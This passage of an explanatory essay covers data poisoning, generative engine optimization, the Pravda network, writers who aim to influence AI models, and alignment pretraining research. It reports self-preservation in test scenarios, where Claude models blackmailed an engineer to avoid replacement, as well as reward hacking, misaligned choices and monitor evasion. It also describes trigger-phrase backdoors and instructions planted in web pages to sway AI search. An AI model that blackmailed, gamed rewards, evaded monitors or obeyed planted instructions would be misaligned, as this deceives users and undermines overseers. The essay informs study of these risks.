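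Producing gibberish is also a much simpler behavior than expressing an opinion. A planted opinion would have to appear in answers to questions worded in many different ways, without a trigger phrase, and persist through post-training, when developers adjust how a model discusses contested subjects. Souly, Rando and colleagues also used triggers when they poisoned models during fine-tuning, including to make them comply with harmful requests, and again found that the number of documents mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers caution that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more complicated behavior.

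The researchers also put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker on the web would have to get half-gibberish pages past filters meant to remove them. Subtler text might pass, particularly if it is about a product or person few others mention, but writing it would be closer to persuasion than to sabotage.

### Protection, cost or protest?

Glaze still offers some protection against a copyist who doesn't try to remove it. When Hönig and colleagues trained on cloaked pictures without cleaning them, the copies were clearly worse than those from uncloaked pictures, though better than the Chicago team's results implied. A copyist who cleans the pictures first can probably undo most of the protection, and general-purpose image models have made cleaning easier.

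Nightshade's developers never promised that kind of protection. They said their goal was "to increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying artists became a reasonable alternative (quoted in MediaNama, 2024). Ben Zhao, who leads the team with Heather Zheng, compared it to putting hot sauce in a lunch that keeps disappearing from the office fridge, according to The Week's *Nightshade*. So far, these tools seem to make more work for artists than for model developers. Glaze takes about seven minutes per picture on an ordinary computer processor, so cloaking a portfolio of 200 would take about a day. A model developer can build a detector once and run it on every picture it collects.

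Artists may find the effort worthwhile for other reasons. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* recounts that before Glaze existed, the illustrator Karla Ortiz told the team she would love a tool that produced bananas whenever someone put her name in a prompt. She was also about to sue several AI companies. Another artist, Zakuga, found some peace of mind in the cloaking tools, according to Scientific American. Whether or not Nightshade has harmed a model, it has had some success as a protest, with 250,000 downloads in its first five days and a good deal of press coverage.

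Shan, Ding and colleagues also argue that Nightshade would be useful even if developers could detect it, because developers would then leave the poisoned pictures out. It would work as an opt-out that, unlike robots.txt, stays with a picture when someone copies it to another site. LightShed weakens this argument because developers can use it to clean the pictures and train on them anyway. Hanna Foerster, who led the LightShed work, told the University of Cambridge that artists who use Nightshade are "still at risk" of having their work used without consent.

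If a developer discards cloaked pictures, its training data has less work from artists who object to training, which is a selection effect. If it cleans the pictures instead, it gets nearly the same data as if nobody had objected. Nightshade was designed to cause misreporting, which happens only if the developer does neither.

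## How do people write to be cited by AI search engines?

Unlike Glaze's users, many businesses want AI systems to pick up their words and repeat them to customers, and some now write web pages for that purpose. Marketers call this generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice of designing pages to rank higher in search results. GEO works mainly through retrieval, in which a system fetches pages when someone asks a question, so a seller can influence an answer without changing any model's training.

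### From question to citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to stop tomatoes splitting, and a company that sells watering kits wants to be in the answer. The chatbot first decides whether to search the web. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, cites tests in which ChatGPT answered 58 percent of Swiss queries without searching. The company's page can't affect such answers unless the model learned something from it in training.

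If the chatbot does search, a model turns the question into one or more queries, such as "tomato splitting causes" and "even watering tomatoes". The company can use the same phrases on its page, but it has less control over what the model adds to the queries. Mohanadasan (2026), in *ChatGPT Already Knows Who It'll Recommend Before It Searches*, read 60 conversations and found that ChatGPT put brand names into its queries before fetching any page. It presumably learned those names in training, which would give established brands an advantage.

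A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. To rank well, the company depends on ordinary SEO, which means having a relevant page that crawlers can reach and other sites link to. The system next selects some of these pages, or passages from them, for the model to read. A passage that answers the question in two sentences is probably easier to select than one that depends on three earlier paragraphs.

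Finally, the model writes an answer and attaches citations to some of its sentences. The company can include something easy to reuse on its page, such as a figure or a quotation from a plant scientist. Most pages that get this far still go uncited. ChatGPT cited only 3.1 percent of 3,554 retrieved pages, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GEO*.

Writing for AI search engines doesn't change the model itself, but crawlers that gather training data may also copy the page, so the text can still be used to train a later model.

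### The study that named the practice

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) introduced the term and tested nine ways of editing a page. They collected 10,000 queries and saved the text of the top five Google results for each. For each query in the test set, they had a language model edit one of the five pages, chosen at random. They then gave all five pages to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote an answer with citations.

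Their main measure of visibility adds up the words in every sentence that cites a page, giving more weight to sentences near the top:

visibility = sum of (words in sentence × e^(−position ÷ number of sentences))

The last sentence of an answer counts about 37 percent as much as one at the very top, because the researchers assumed that people read the top more carefully. If a sentence cites two pages, its words are divided between them. The researchers then scaled the scores so that the five pages' scores for an answer add up to 100.

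An unedited page scored 19.3 on average. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2, a gain of 41 percent. This result is the main source of the often repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%". Keyword stuffing, the old SEO trick of repeating the words people search for, lowered the score to 17.7. In a smaller test on Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations raised the score from 24.1 to 29.1.

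Aggarwal and colleagues gave the pages directly to the model in one test and uploaded them to Perplexity as files in the other, so neither test shows whether a search would have found the edited page. Martinez points out that the 40 percent increase is in a page's share of the answer's text, not in its number of readers.

The edits also didn't have to be true to raise a page's visibility. On a page about whether robots should replace workers, the editing model inserted "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade". The study gives no source for the 70% figure, but the page's visibility rose by 65.5 percent.

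### Do the edits still help?

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of edit on the same queries with two newer models. The table shows the edited page's share of the answer, using nearly the same measure.

| Edit | GPT-3.5 (2023 study) | gpt-oss-120b (2026 study) | Llama 3.3 70B (2026 study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
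| Add statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Cite sources | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Stuff with keywords | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |

Quotations now produce a gain of 10 to 12 percent, down from 41 percent. The newer models may be less influenced by them, but the 2026 study also used different instructions for the rewriting, which could explain some of the drop.

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found even less benefit from editing pages. It tested edits on about 1,900 queries, including both product recommendations and questions, and measured how much earlier the model cited a page after the edit. By its count, only three of 54 combinations of edit and subject brought a statistically significant improvement, all in product recommendations. The best edit, a summary at the top of the page, moved retail products up about a third of a place on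 average. Adding statistics moved pages down half a place on general web questions.

A page's position in the text given to the model mattered far more. When the researchers moved a retail product to the front, the model cited it 2.8 places earlier on average. A page's author can't change its position directly, but ordinary SEO aims at something similar.

Puerto and colleagues attribute their disagreement with the 2023 study to differences in what was measured, because a model can write more about a page without citing it any earlier. This probably explains part of the disagreement. They also argue that the 2023 study's position-adjusted scores support their own conclusion, but that is hard to accept because quotations raised that score by 41 percent.

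Editing a page can even make it harder to find. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) tested edits in a complete search system with 171,003 documents. According to Martinez's summary, rewriting only the main text of pages made them about 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 results, and the final answers cited them 6 percent less often.

The most recent test used commercial chatbots and real web pages. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six pages about the same product for each. One page had the original text, and the other five had versions revised using five GEO methods. The researchers then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses and asked each to rank the six pages.

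A method called CORE adds text to a product description and keeps revising it based on how models rank the result. Its text came first for 66 to 76 percent of the brands, while the original text came first for 10 percent at most. CORE had an advantage here because its last revisions used rankings from ChatGPT. Its lead also depended on the order of the addresses. With the addresses in two other orders, Gemini put CORE first for only 24 and 29 percent of brands. Claude, which received the text directly instead of visiting the pages, usually ranked CORE last and most often preferred the original.

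These results show that rewriting a page can still change which product a chatbot recommends among pages it has been told to read. The researchers supplied the addresses, so they didn't test whether a chatbot would find the pages itself.

### When competitors copy

Suppose five gardening sites have equally good pages about split tomatoes, and each supplies 20 percent of a chatbot's answer. One site adds quotations to its page, which makes the model draw on it 1.5 times as much as on each of the others. Its share rises to 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 4), or 27.3 percent, close to the 2023 result. The other owners notice and add quotations too.

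| Pages with quotations | Share of each page with them | Share of each page without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | – |

Once all five sites have quotations, the first site's gain is gone, and the owners have done extra work only to keep the shares they started with. They have to keep the quotations, because a site that removed them would see its share fall from 20 percent to 14.3 percent. Readers benefit if the quotations are real and useful, but are misled if the owners made them up.

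Puerto and colleagues found this pattern when they applied the same edit to more and more of the ten products in a search. The average gain shrank steadily and approached zero when all ten had the edit. Ten products can't all move up, which mostly explains the end point, but the steady decline shows that early adopters benefit at the expense of the rest.

Real pages start with unequal visibility, so attention can still shift between them when they all use the same tactic. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115 percent in visibility and the top one lost 30 percent. They saw this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. But a page ranked fifth probably starts with a small share of visibility, so even doubling it may not add much.

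Website owners can respond to copying by looking for edits that their competitors haven't made. Sourirajan and colleagues trained a model to read the competing pages and choose a combination of edits for the page it was promoting. When no competitors optimized their pages, this raised the page's share from 20.0 to 32.6 percent on one of the two models. The advantage shrank as more competitors edited their pages, but more slowly than with other methods.

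A search engine could also change what it rewards. In simulations reported in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engines* (2026), an engine favored pages whose sources supported their facts and penalized signs of manipulation. Compared with conventional defenses, this led page owners to make more substantive edits and produced better answers, while the owners got about as much exposure as before.

### What companies do, and what Google allows

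It is hard to tell how much of the web people have already optimized for AI. In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize pages optimized for AI and ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. It flagged 8.9 percent of them. Among pages with a last-modified date, the flagged share rose from 7.0 percent for 2024 to 12.8 percent for 2025 and 16.4 percent for 2026.

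The researchers call these figures estimates, and the rise may be smaller than it looks. In tests on pages that nobody had optimized, the program's false-alarm rate differed by about 11 percentage points between AI-written and human-written pages. If the rate was higher for AI-written pages, as seems likely, the program would flag more pages every year simply because more of the web is AI-written. Flagged pages made up 9.1 percent of Gemini's results and 8.1 percent of ordinary Google results, so Gemini wasn't clearly more likely to return them.

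Companies also try to get mentioned on other people's pages. The trade publication Search Engine Journal has promoted a session with "Reddit Experts" on how to get into the threads that AI cites. The incentive to plant praise is worrying for anyone who treats forum posts as a record of what people think, because a paid recommendation can look sincere.

There is little evidence that writing for AI search engines brings customers. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT rose to 5.7 times their earlier level after the owners optimized some pages. Visits to the pages they hadn't changed also rose, to 3.5 times the earlier level, because more people were using ChatGPT. The researchers' best estimate was that the edits multiplied visits by 1.8, but one of their checks suggested that this increase could be due to chance. In a study of 112 startups that Martinez also cites, ChatGPT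 recognized 99 percent of the products by name but mentioned them in response to only 3 percent of general requests for a recommendation.

Google has responded with advice and rules. Its guide to AI search, announced in May (Google, 2026), describes GEO as "still SEO". Search Engine Journal's summary of the guide lists several popular tactics that site owners can ignore, including rewriting pages for AI, cutting them into small chunks and seeking inauthentic mentions on other sites.

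The advice may be sound for Google, whose AI features draw on its ordinary search index, but other chatbots may work differently. Even on Google, one audit in Martinez's survey found that 53 percent of the websites cited in AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, were missing from the top ten ordinary results. Google may have found them through the extra queries it says it generates from a question.

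On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its spam policies. The addition made clear that its existing rules applied to these responses, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The policies forbid hidden text, such as white words on a white background, and mass-produced pages that offer readers little. Google may rank an offending site lower or remove it from the results. Adding a genuine quotation to a page breaks none of these rules, and Google would have difficulty catching an invented statistic in an otherwise useful article.

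### Invented claims

Kong and colleagues checked the numbers in their rewritten product descriptions against the products' specifications. All 80 descriptions rewritten to include statistics contained unsupported numbers, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". The instructions for this method allow hypothetical data, so the result reflects the method more than it reflects sellers in general. The invented numbers didn't help much, since these pages came first for only 5 to 11 percent of the brands.

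Planting a claim can be easier when nobody else has written about the subject. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes researchers who invented a concept and posted about it on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited it within a week. The researchers' posts on other topics mostly failed to appear in the answers. A search for an invented term may return only the pages its inventors wrote, whereas posts on an established subject compete with everything else written about it. The rare trigger phrase in the poisoning experiments had a similar advantage.

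Someone who wants to promote a false claim on a busier subject can make it look better supported by publishing it on one of their websites and citing that page from another, as Chu and colleagues describe. A person who visited both sites might notice the connection, but a chatbot's answer shows only a sentence with a link. On the pages the researchers' program flagged, 69 percent of citations led to sources that were hard for readers to check or had little editorial oversight. The figure covers only flagged pages, so it doesn't show that they are worse than other pages.

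Another method is to put instructions to the model in the page itself. In experiments that Martinez considers the strongest published demonstration of this, AI search systems recommended a fictitious camera 59 percent of the time with such instructions, up from 34 percent without them. The companies behind these systems have since changed their products.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to do this for political purposes is a network of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model for European languages, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. It had more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that the articles were apparently meant more to flood language models' training data than to reach human readers, a tactic they call LLM grooming.

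In early 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false stories that the network had spread. About a third of the responses repeated them. Later that year Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues published a small audit of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. About 5 percent of responses repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to the network's sites.

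The two audits measured different things, so both figures could be right. NewsGuard chose stories it already knew the network was promoting, and some of its prompts assumed the false story was true or asked the chatbot to write it up as true. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims.

The researchers also disagree about the cause. Alyukov and colleagues argue that chatbots cite the network mainly on subjects where there is a "data void", meaning that reputable outlets have published little. On this view, a chatbot that searches for an obscure rumor repeats the network's version because it finds nothing better, much as the search tools repeated the invented concept. This could happen even if the network's millions of articles hadn't changed what any model learned in training. Some of the chatbots in NewsGuard's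 audit linked to the network's articles, which also suggests retrieval but doesn't rule out an effect on training. Asking the same models the same questions without web search would help to distinguish the two explanations.

If data voids are the main cause, news publishers that block AI crawlers may be making the problem worse, because misinformation sites rarely block them. The developers of TildeOpen removed the network's sites from the model's training data, but a chatbot built on the model could still find the articles through a web search unless its search tool also excluded them.

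## Can writers shape future models by writing for them?

Investigators think the Pravda network publishes mainly to influence language models. A few well-known writers also say openly that they write for models, and urge others to do the same. They hope future models trained on their work will repeat their ideas, share their values or even imitate them.

### Why some people write for AI

The economist and blogger Tyler Cowen uses language models at least ten times as often as Google and expects other people to follow. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) argues that writers can therefore extend their influence by persuading a model even slightly. He also suggests that writing for models offers a kind of immortality. Most writers, even famous ones, are eventually forgotten, but their great-grandchildren could learn what they thought from a model trained on their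 work.

Cowen recommends making your writing free to read, covering many subjects, and telling the AI what upsets you and what you treasure. He also recommends being nice to AI systems. People tend to favor those who treat them well, and AI systems learned from people, so they may do the same, though he admits this is conjecture. According to Athenaeum Review, he encourages readers of his latest book to use an AI assistant alongside the text or instead of it.

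The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen is more worried about being left out of training data. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern says that people who stop posting because they object to AI training, or fear that software will identify them by their style, are "erasing" their values and preferences from future models. He would pay to have his website in the training data. He thinks writing now is urgent because later models may learn largely from text that earlier models produced, so early writing could affect all the models that follow. As evidence that a writer can influence models, he mentions a "Gwern" mentor character that they reportedly adopt when discussing what they are.

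In *Paying AIs to Read My Books*, a post on his blog The Technium, technology writer Kevin Kelly predicts that authors will soon pay AI companies to train on their work. He felt honored when he found four of his books in a pirated library that Anthropic had downloaded. Kelly fears obscurity, and argues that if people get their answers from AI, a book the AI wasn't trained on might as well not exist. He expects authors to write "AI-friendly" books with clear structures and explicit arguments.

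These writers are still a small group, as Dan Kagan-Kans (2025) acknowledges in *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, published in The American Scholar, but their advice could change what people publish. Gwern's advice would encourage people who might otherwise withdraw to keep posting, which would reduce selection in who posts. Cowen suggests that people flatter AI systems, which would cause misreporting if anyone praised them insincerely.

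### Three aims and their problems

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes three aims: teaching models what you know, convincing them of what you believe, and helping them simulate you.

He objects least to writing that teaches models. ChatGPT sometimes refers him to his own posts, and he would be pleased if it sent the next thousand people there too. Some of those referrals may come from web search rather than training. He expects such writing to be useful for only a few years, until models can review the evidence as well as he can. That limit applies mainly to summaries of published work. A gardener who records how 12 kinds of tomato did in a wet summer supplies information that a model can't work out from other pages.

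Persuading future models is harder. Alexander gives the example of writing a good argument for atheism. He expects AI companies to train their models to be neutral on religion regardless of what is on the web. Even if they didn't, he thinks their other training would affect a model's religious opinions, much as training for helpfulness seems to push models toward Buddhism. If a model instead averaged everything people had written about religion, his essay would have almost no effect. If it could reason about religion better than he can, his essay would be unnecessary. Writing would help only if models could be persuaded by a good argument but couldn't think of it themselves.

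Kagan-Kans says the same disagreement is about whether early influence compounds, as Gwern hopes, or fades as models get smarter. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told him that if it fades, people would have "an overall rather uninspiring amount of influence". Kagan-Kans thinks writing for models may still be worthwhile, just as people vote without expecting to decide an election.

Alexander's argument is most convincing for subjects like religion, which millions of people have written about and which companies have reason to handle carefully. It is weaker for a question like whether software teams should promote people who mainly coordinate others. Few people have written about that, and a company is unlikely to train its model to be neutral on it.

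Alexander finds the third aim creepy. He dislikes AI imitations of his style, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could recreate him in particular, because many people have similar opinions and writing styles. He is tempted by the hope that an AI able to model him would move toward his values, but he isn't sure he has the right to impose his tastes on people in the distant future.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models matched human behavior better before post-training than after it in almost every case. The average difference was small, but it grew across successive generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family. The study concerned people in general, so it doesn't show how well a model can imitate one blogger, but it suggests that a finished chatbot is unlikely to be a faithful copy of anyone.

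The software engineer Sean Goedecke defends only the first aim. In *Writing for AIs is a good way to reach more humans*, he says he writes to spread a few ideas about engineering and doesn't mind whether people read them on his blog or in a chatbot's answer, so he publishes a lot, without a paywall, on pages that crawlers can easily read. He sees no reason to change his style, and thinks being nice to AI will work no better than being nice to Google.

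Goedecke's example is "glue work", a term for the poorly rewarded coordination that holds a team together. Tanya Reilly popularized the term in a talk, and GPT-5 used it at once when Goedecke asked about coordination work. He points out that training data contain far more discussion of a well-known post than copies of it. Reilly's term probably reached the model because so many engineers had adopted it. This supports writing things that people want to repeat, and suggests that a writer read only by crawlers has little chance of influencing a model.

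### Adding and removing text about AI

To show that a single essay changed a model, researchers would have to train it twice, once with the essay and once without, and the difference would probably be too small to detect. They have instead added or removed a whole category of text, usually text about AI, to find out whether stories about hostile AI make models behave badly, a possibility they call self-fulfilling misalignment. A misaligned model acts against what its developers or users intend, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown.

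Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens. The researchers trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most material about AI removed, along with fiction about sinister machines. The other two each got the ordinary text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of new documents, roughly 1 percent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Other language models wrote these documents as news articles, research papers, stories and plot summaries.

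The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it two sets of situations, 4,174 in total. Each situation had two possible actions. In one situation, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The team had written about 2,800 documents of each kind for every situation in the first set, which drew on articles and podcasts, but none for the second set, which drew on a textbook.

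| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Examples of good behavior had by far the largest effect, which extended to situations the documents hadn't covered. The evidence that hostile AI stories do harm is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45 and 51 percent could both come from models with no strong tendency either way. The extra hostile documents also made no difference on the textbook questions. Removing AI text helped on both sets, but the filter also removed neutral and favorable text, so the improvement doesn't show that hostile stories caused the harm.

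Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, on ordinary conversations and on examples of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 34 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra hostile documents also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier to train away later, although hostile documents added only near the end of training left a lasting increase in misalignment.

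Timing mattered less for the good examples. Adding 500 million tokens of them in the last 1 percent of training before post-training gave a final rate of 15.2 percent. Spreading ten times as many tokens throughout training gave 13.2 percent.

These are small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team could train each only once. Even so, the amounts show how much writing it might take to influence a model. The model that behaved best was trained on about 7.5 million documents written for the purpose. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Apertus was, 1 percent would be 150 billion tokens, or 50 million essays of 3,000 tokens each. Nobody knows whether a larger model needs the same share or only the same number of documents.

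### How much does post-training override?

OpenAI repeated part of the experiment on a stronger model. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), its researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents. They did this in midtraining, a stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. They trained one version on documents about well-behaved AI and another on documents about badly behaved AI, while a third skipped midtraining. They then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training.

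On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on sets of text about AI mostly scored about the same as each other, and as well as or better than the version trained on neither set. On tests where the models carried out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, the three average scores were indistinguishable.

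The similar scores in conversation suggest that the subject of the documents mattered more than their moral. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about AI misbehavior of any kind makes it more salient to a model, which may then learn good behavior faster during later training. It also says 340 million tokens may have been too few, or the documents may work better earlier in training.

Anthropic had more success with documents about its own model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in fictional emergencies, including one where the AI could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. They trained a model on stories about admirable AI and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic thinks Claude should think and behave. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail.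 In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

Kutasov and colleagues think earlier Claude models treated the emergency as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AI characters do in science fiction. The models behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That suggests the safety training had become tied to the name, but it doesn't show where the bad behavior came from, since a model could also learn blackmail from stories about desperate employees.

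The two companies' results differ partly because Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would then play, while OpenAI's were about assorted fictional AI systems, and nothing in the later training connected the model to the good ones. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested this connection directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* by inserting short first-person moral comments, averaging 53 tokens, into about a tenth of a 3-billion-parameter model's training documents. The comments improved the model's choices in unfamiliar dilemmas only if they appeared from the start of training, and much of the benefit depended on post-training that used the same voice.

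Tice and colleagues had found that late insertion worked nearly as well, so researchers don't agree about timing. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) somewhat supports starting early. It found that models form internal representations of character traits very early in pretraining, and that researchers can use these to steer the finished model.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that post-training can override what a model learned from earlier documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter for doing this fairly. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the fair crew was also the cheapest. When the fair crew was later not the cheapest, the model followed the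 charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the sample decisions (2 percent) changed to favor the cheapest crew over the fair one, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

It could still recall the charter, however, and its answers favored following rules over making a profit. Someone who checked their influence by asking a chatbot for its opinions could get the answer they hoped for even if the model's actions didn't match it.

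Alexander's objection therefore holds where post-training addresses the matter, even briefly. Developers can also teach good conduct without relying on documents. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic situations improved behavior well beyond the subjects covered in training. But when post-training examples are ambiguous, as they were when the fair crew was always the cheapest, the documents a model was trained on earlier can determine what it learns from those examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* reports that two models given identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were first trained on different explanations of the behavior.

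### Five thousand hopeful novels

If examples of well-behaved AI in training data make models behave better, someone could try to supply them in bulk, as Aaron Silverbook proposed in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*. He guessed that a typical training set held about 700 million words of fiction about misbehaving AI and 300 million about well-behaved AI. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he estimated that doubling the supply of good examples would cost about $7,000.

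Alexander once joked that if stories about dangerous AI really made AI dangerous, a few thousand books about nice AI would solve the problem. His grants program later gave Silverbook $5,000 to try it. "At the time, I thought I was joking," he wrote in the grant announcement, quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025).

Silverbook describes the result in *Silicon Morality Plays*. The 5,000 novels retell existing plots, such as that of *Huckleberry Finn*, with a kind and helpful AI companion added. He borrowed plots because models that invented their own let the stories run on too long. He released the novels as a dataset for researchers to download, rather than flooding the internet with them as he had proposed. Even if a crawler found them, filters for repetitive or low-quality text might remove many.

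Silverbook's team next produced half a billion tokens of stories about angelic beings who love humanity. They wanted to bypass the existing stories about AI by training a model on the new ones and then telling it that it was one of these beings. He didn't expect this to work. *Special Persona Training* reports that Geodesic Research, which produced *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea and found "mildly positive results".

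Tice and colleagues added the same amount of text, half a billion tokens, late in training, and it worked. Silverbook's team evidently produced enough text to affect a model, though the $5,000 grant covered only a small part of the cost. But Geodesic chose to train on Silverbook's stories and decided when in training to use them. A developer that wants such stories can generate its own, as Anthropic did.

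### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

Some people who worry about self-fulfilling misalignment want less text about AI in training data. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* proposes leaving out the main AI safety forums and the main archive of machine-learning papers, ideally by agreement among all developers able to build very powerful systems. *Consider keeping your threat models private* asks writers to withhold such text themselves. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which models trained on text about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) became more likely to do it.

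Writers can also add a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to exclude a document from training data. Like robots.txt, it depends on developers' cooperation, and it doesn't filter out discussions of the document elsewhere that omit the string.

The case for staying silent about bad AI is weak if the worry is that models will imitate what they read. Tice and colleagues got better results by adding good examples than by removing text about AI, and adding the examples worked about as well with or without the removal. Many of their good examples describe an AI that considers doing wrong and decides against it, which is hard to write without mentioning the wrong. In OpenAI's tests, documents about bad AI sometimes produced better behavior than documents about good AI. Researchers who kept quiet would also make it harder for others to find and fix the problems,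 while removing very little text compared with the 9.3 percent of pretraining data that the filter in *Alignment Pretraining* flagged.

A model that learns exactly how developers monitor its reasoning could use that knowledge to avoid detection, even if it has never read a story about hostile machines. Tice and colleagues think developers may still need to filter details of safety measures out of training data. A researcher who has found a way around a monitor has more reason to keep the method out of that data than a novelist has to avoid writing about hostile machines.

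### Facts, opinions and character

Writers have the best chance with facts that few other people have published. Kutasov and colleagues found that a model learned about Claude's constitution better from documents than from the same information in chat form, perhaps because models pick up most of their knowledge from documents. Knowledge of the invented charter also remained after a few examples had reversed the model's behavior. Both experiments used large sets of documents, so they don't show that one page is enough. In the poisoning experiments, models could learn a response to a rare phrase from 250 documents, which suggests that uncommon material doesn't need to make up a fixed share of the data. Writers should state facts plainly, because models can fail to learn a "not", according to research that Baines and colleagues cite. A page that repeats a false rumor to deny it could teach the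 rumor.

None of these experiments tested whether a persuasive essay that a crawler happens to collect can shape a model's opinions, which is what a writer like Cowen has in mind. On religion or party politics, the quantity of other text and the developer's post-training both work against such an essay. On narrow professional questions, an essay might supply the terms a model uses to discuss the subject, as Reilly's talk did, but mainly by first convincing people who then write about it themselves.

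Text can clearly shape a model's character, but the people who have done it controlled the training. They could add thousands or millions of documents, choose when in training to add them, and match the post-training to the text. Writers may have the best chance of shaping a model by working through those people. Alexander met someone with good connections at AI companies who wanted to train models on hundreds of great works of literature and ethics, and who invited him to recommend books. A book on that list could have more influence than thousands of novels left for crawlers to find.

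More text helped in some of these experiments, but it couldn't make up for conflicting examples in post-training. Repetition probably helps when other people restate an idea in their own words. Posting the same essay on ten sites is less useful, because developers remove duplicates.

Quality seems to matter at least as much. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on 30 million tokens of conversations in which an AI refused to do wrong reduced its misaligned choices only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the conversations also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. These were post-training conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about web pages. But Baines and colleagues found something similar with documents. When they replaced examples of an AI following certain rules with general descriptions of it doing so, the model applied those rules less often.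 A story that shows someone returning a lost wallet and explains why may therefore teach a model more than an essay praising honesty.

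## Does knowing that AI is reading make people moralize for show?

Performative moralizing is moral talk meant mainly to affect how an audience sees the speaker. Few people write essays for future models, but anyone who posts an opinion can make it sound nobler than it is. Suppose a woman writes on a neighborhood forum that everyone should return a lost wallet with the cash still inside. She may believe this and hope her neighbors will act on it. She may also want them, or an AI trained on the thread, to think well of her. Moral talk isn't performative just because it's public, since someone who wants to change other people's behavior has to speak where they can hear.

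### Grandstanding and its defenders

*Moral Grandstanding* (Tosi and Warmke, 2016) describes a closely related habit. A grandstander speaks in large part to get others to regard her, or her group, as morally respectable, though this needn't be her only or strongest motive. The paper's test is whether she would be disappointed to learn that nobody thought of her that way. A grandstander in the woman's place would feel let down if the neighbors began returning wallets but gave her no credit. Some people who speak mainly for other reasons would also be disappointed, so grandstanding is slightly broader than performative moralizing.

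Tosi and Warmke list five forms moral grandstanding typically takes, and all of them could appear in the wallet thread. One neighbor repeats what ten others have said, to be seen as on the right side. Another demands prison for anyone who keeps the cash. A third calls something harmless wrong, such as looking inside the wallet for a name. A fourth shows more outrage than a lost wallet deserves, and a fifth announces that anyone who disagrees isn't worth talking to.

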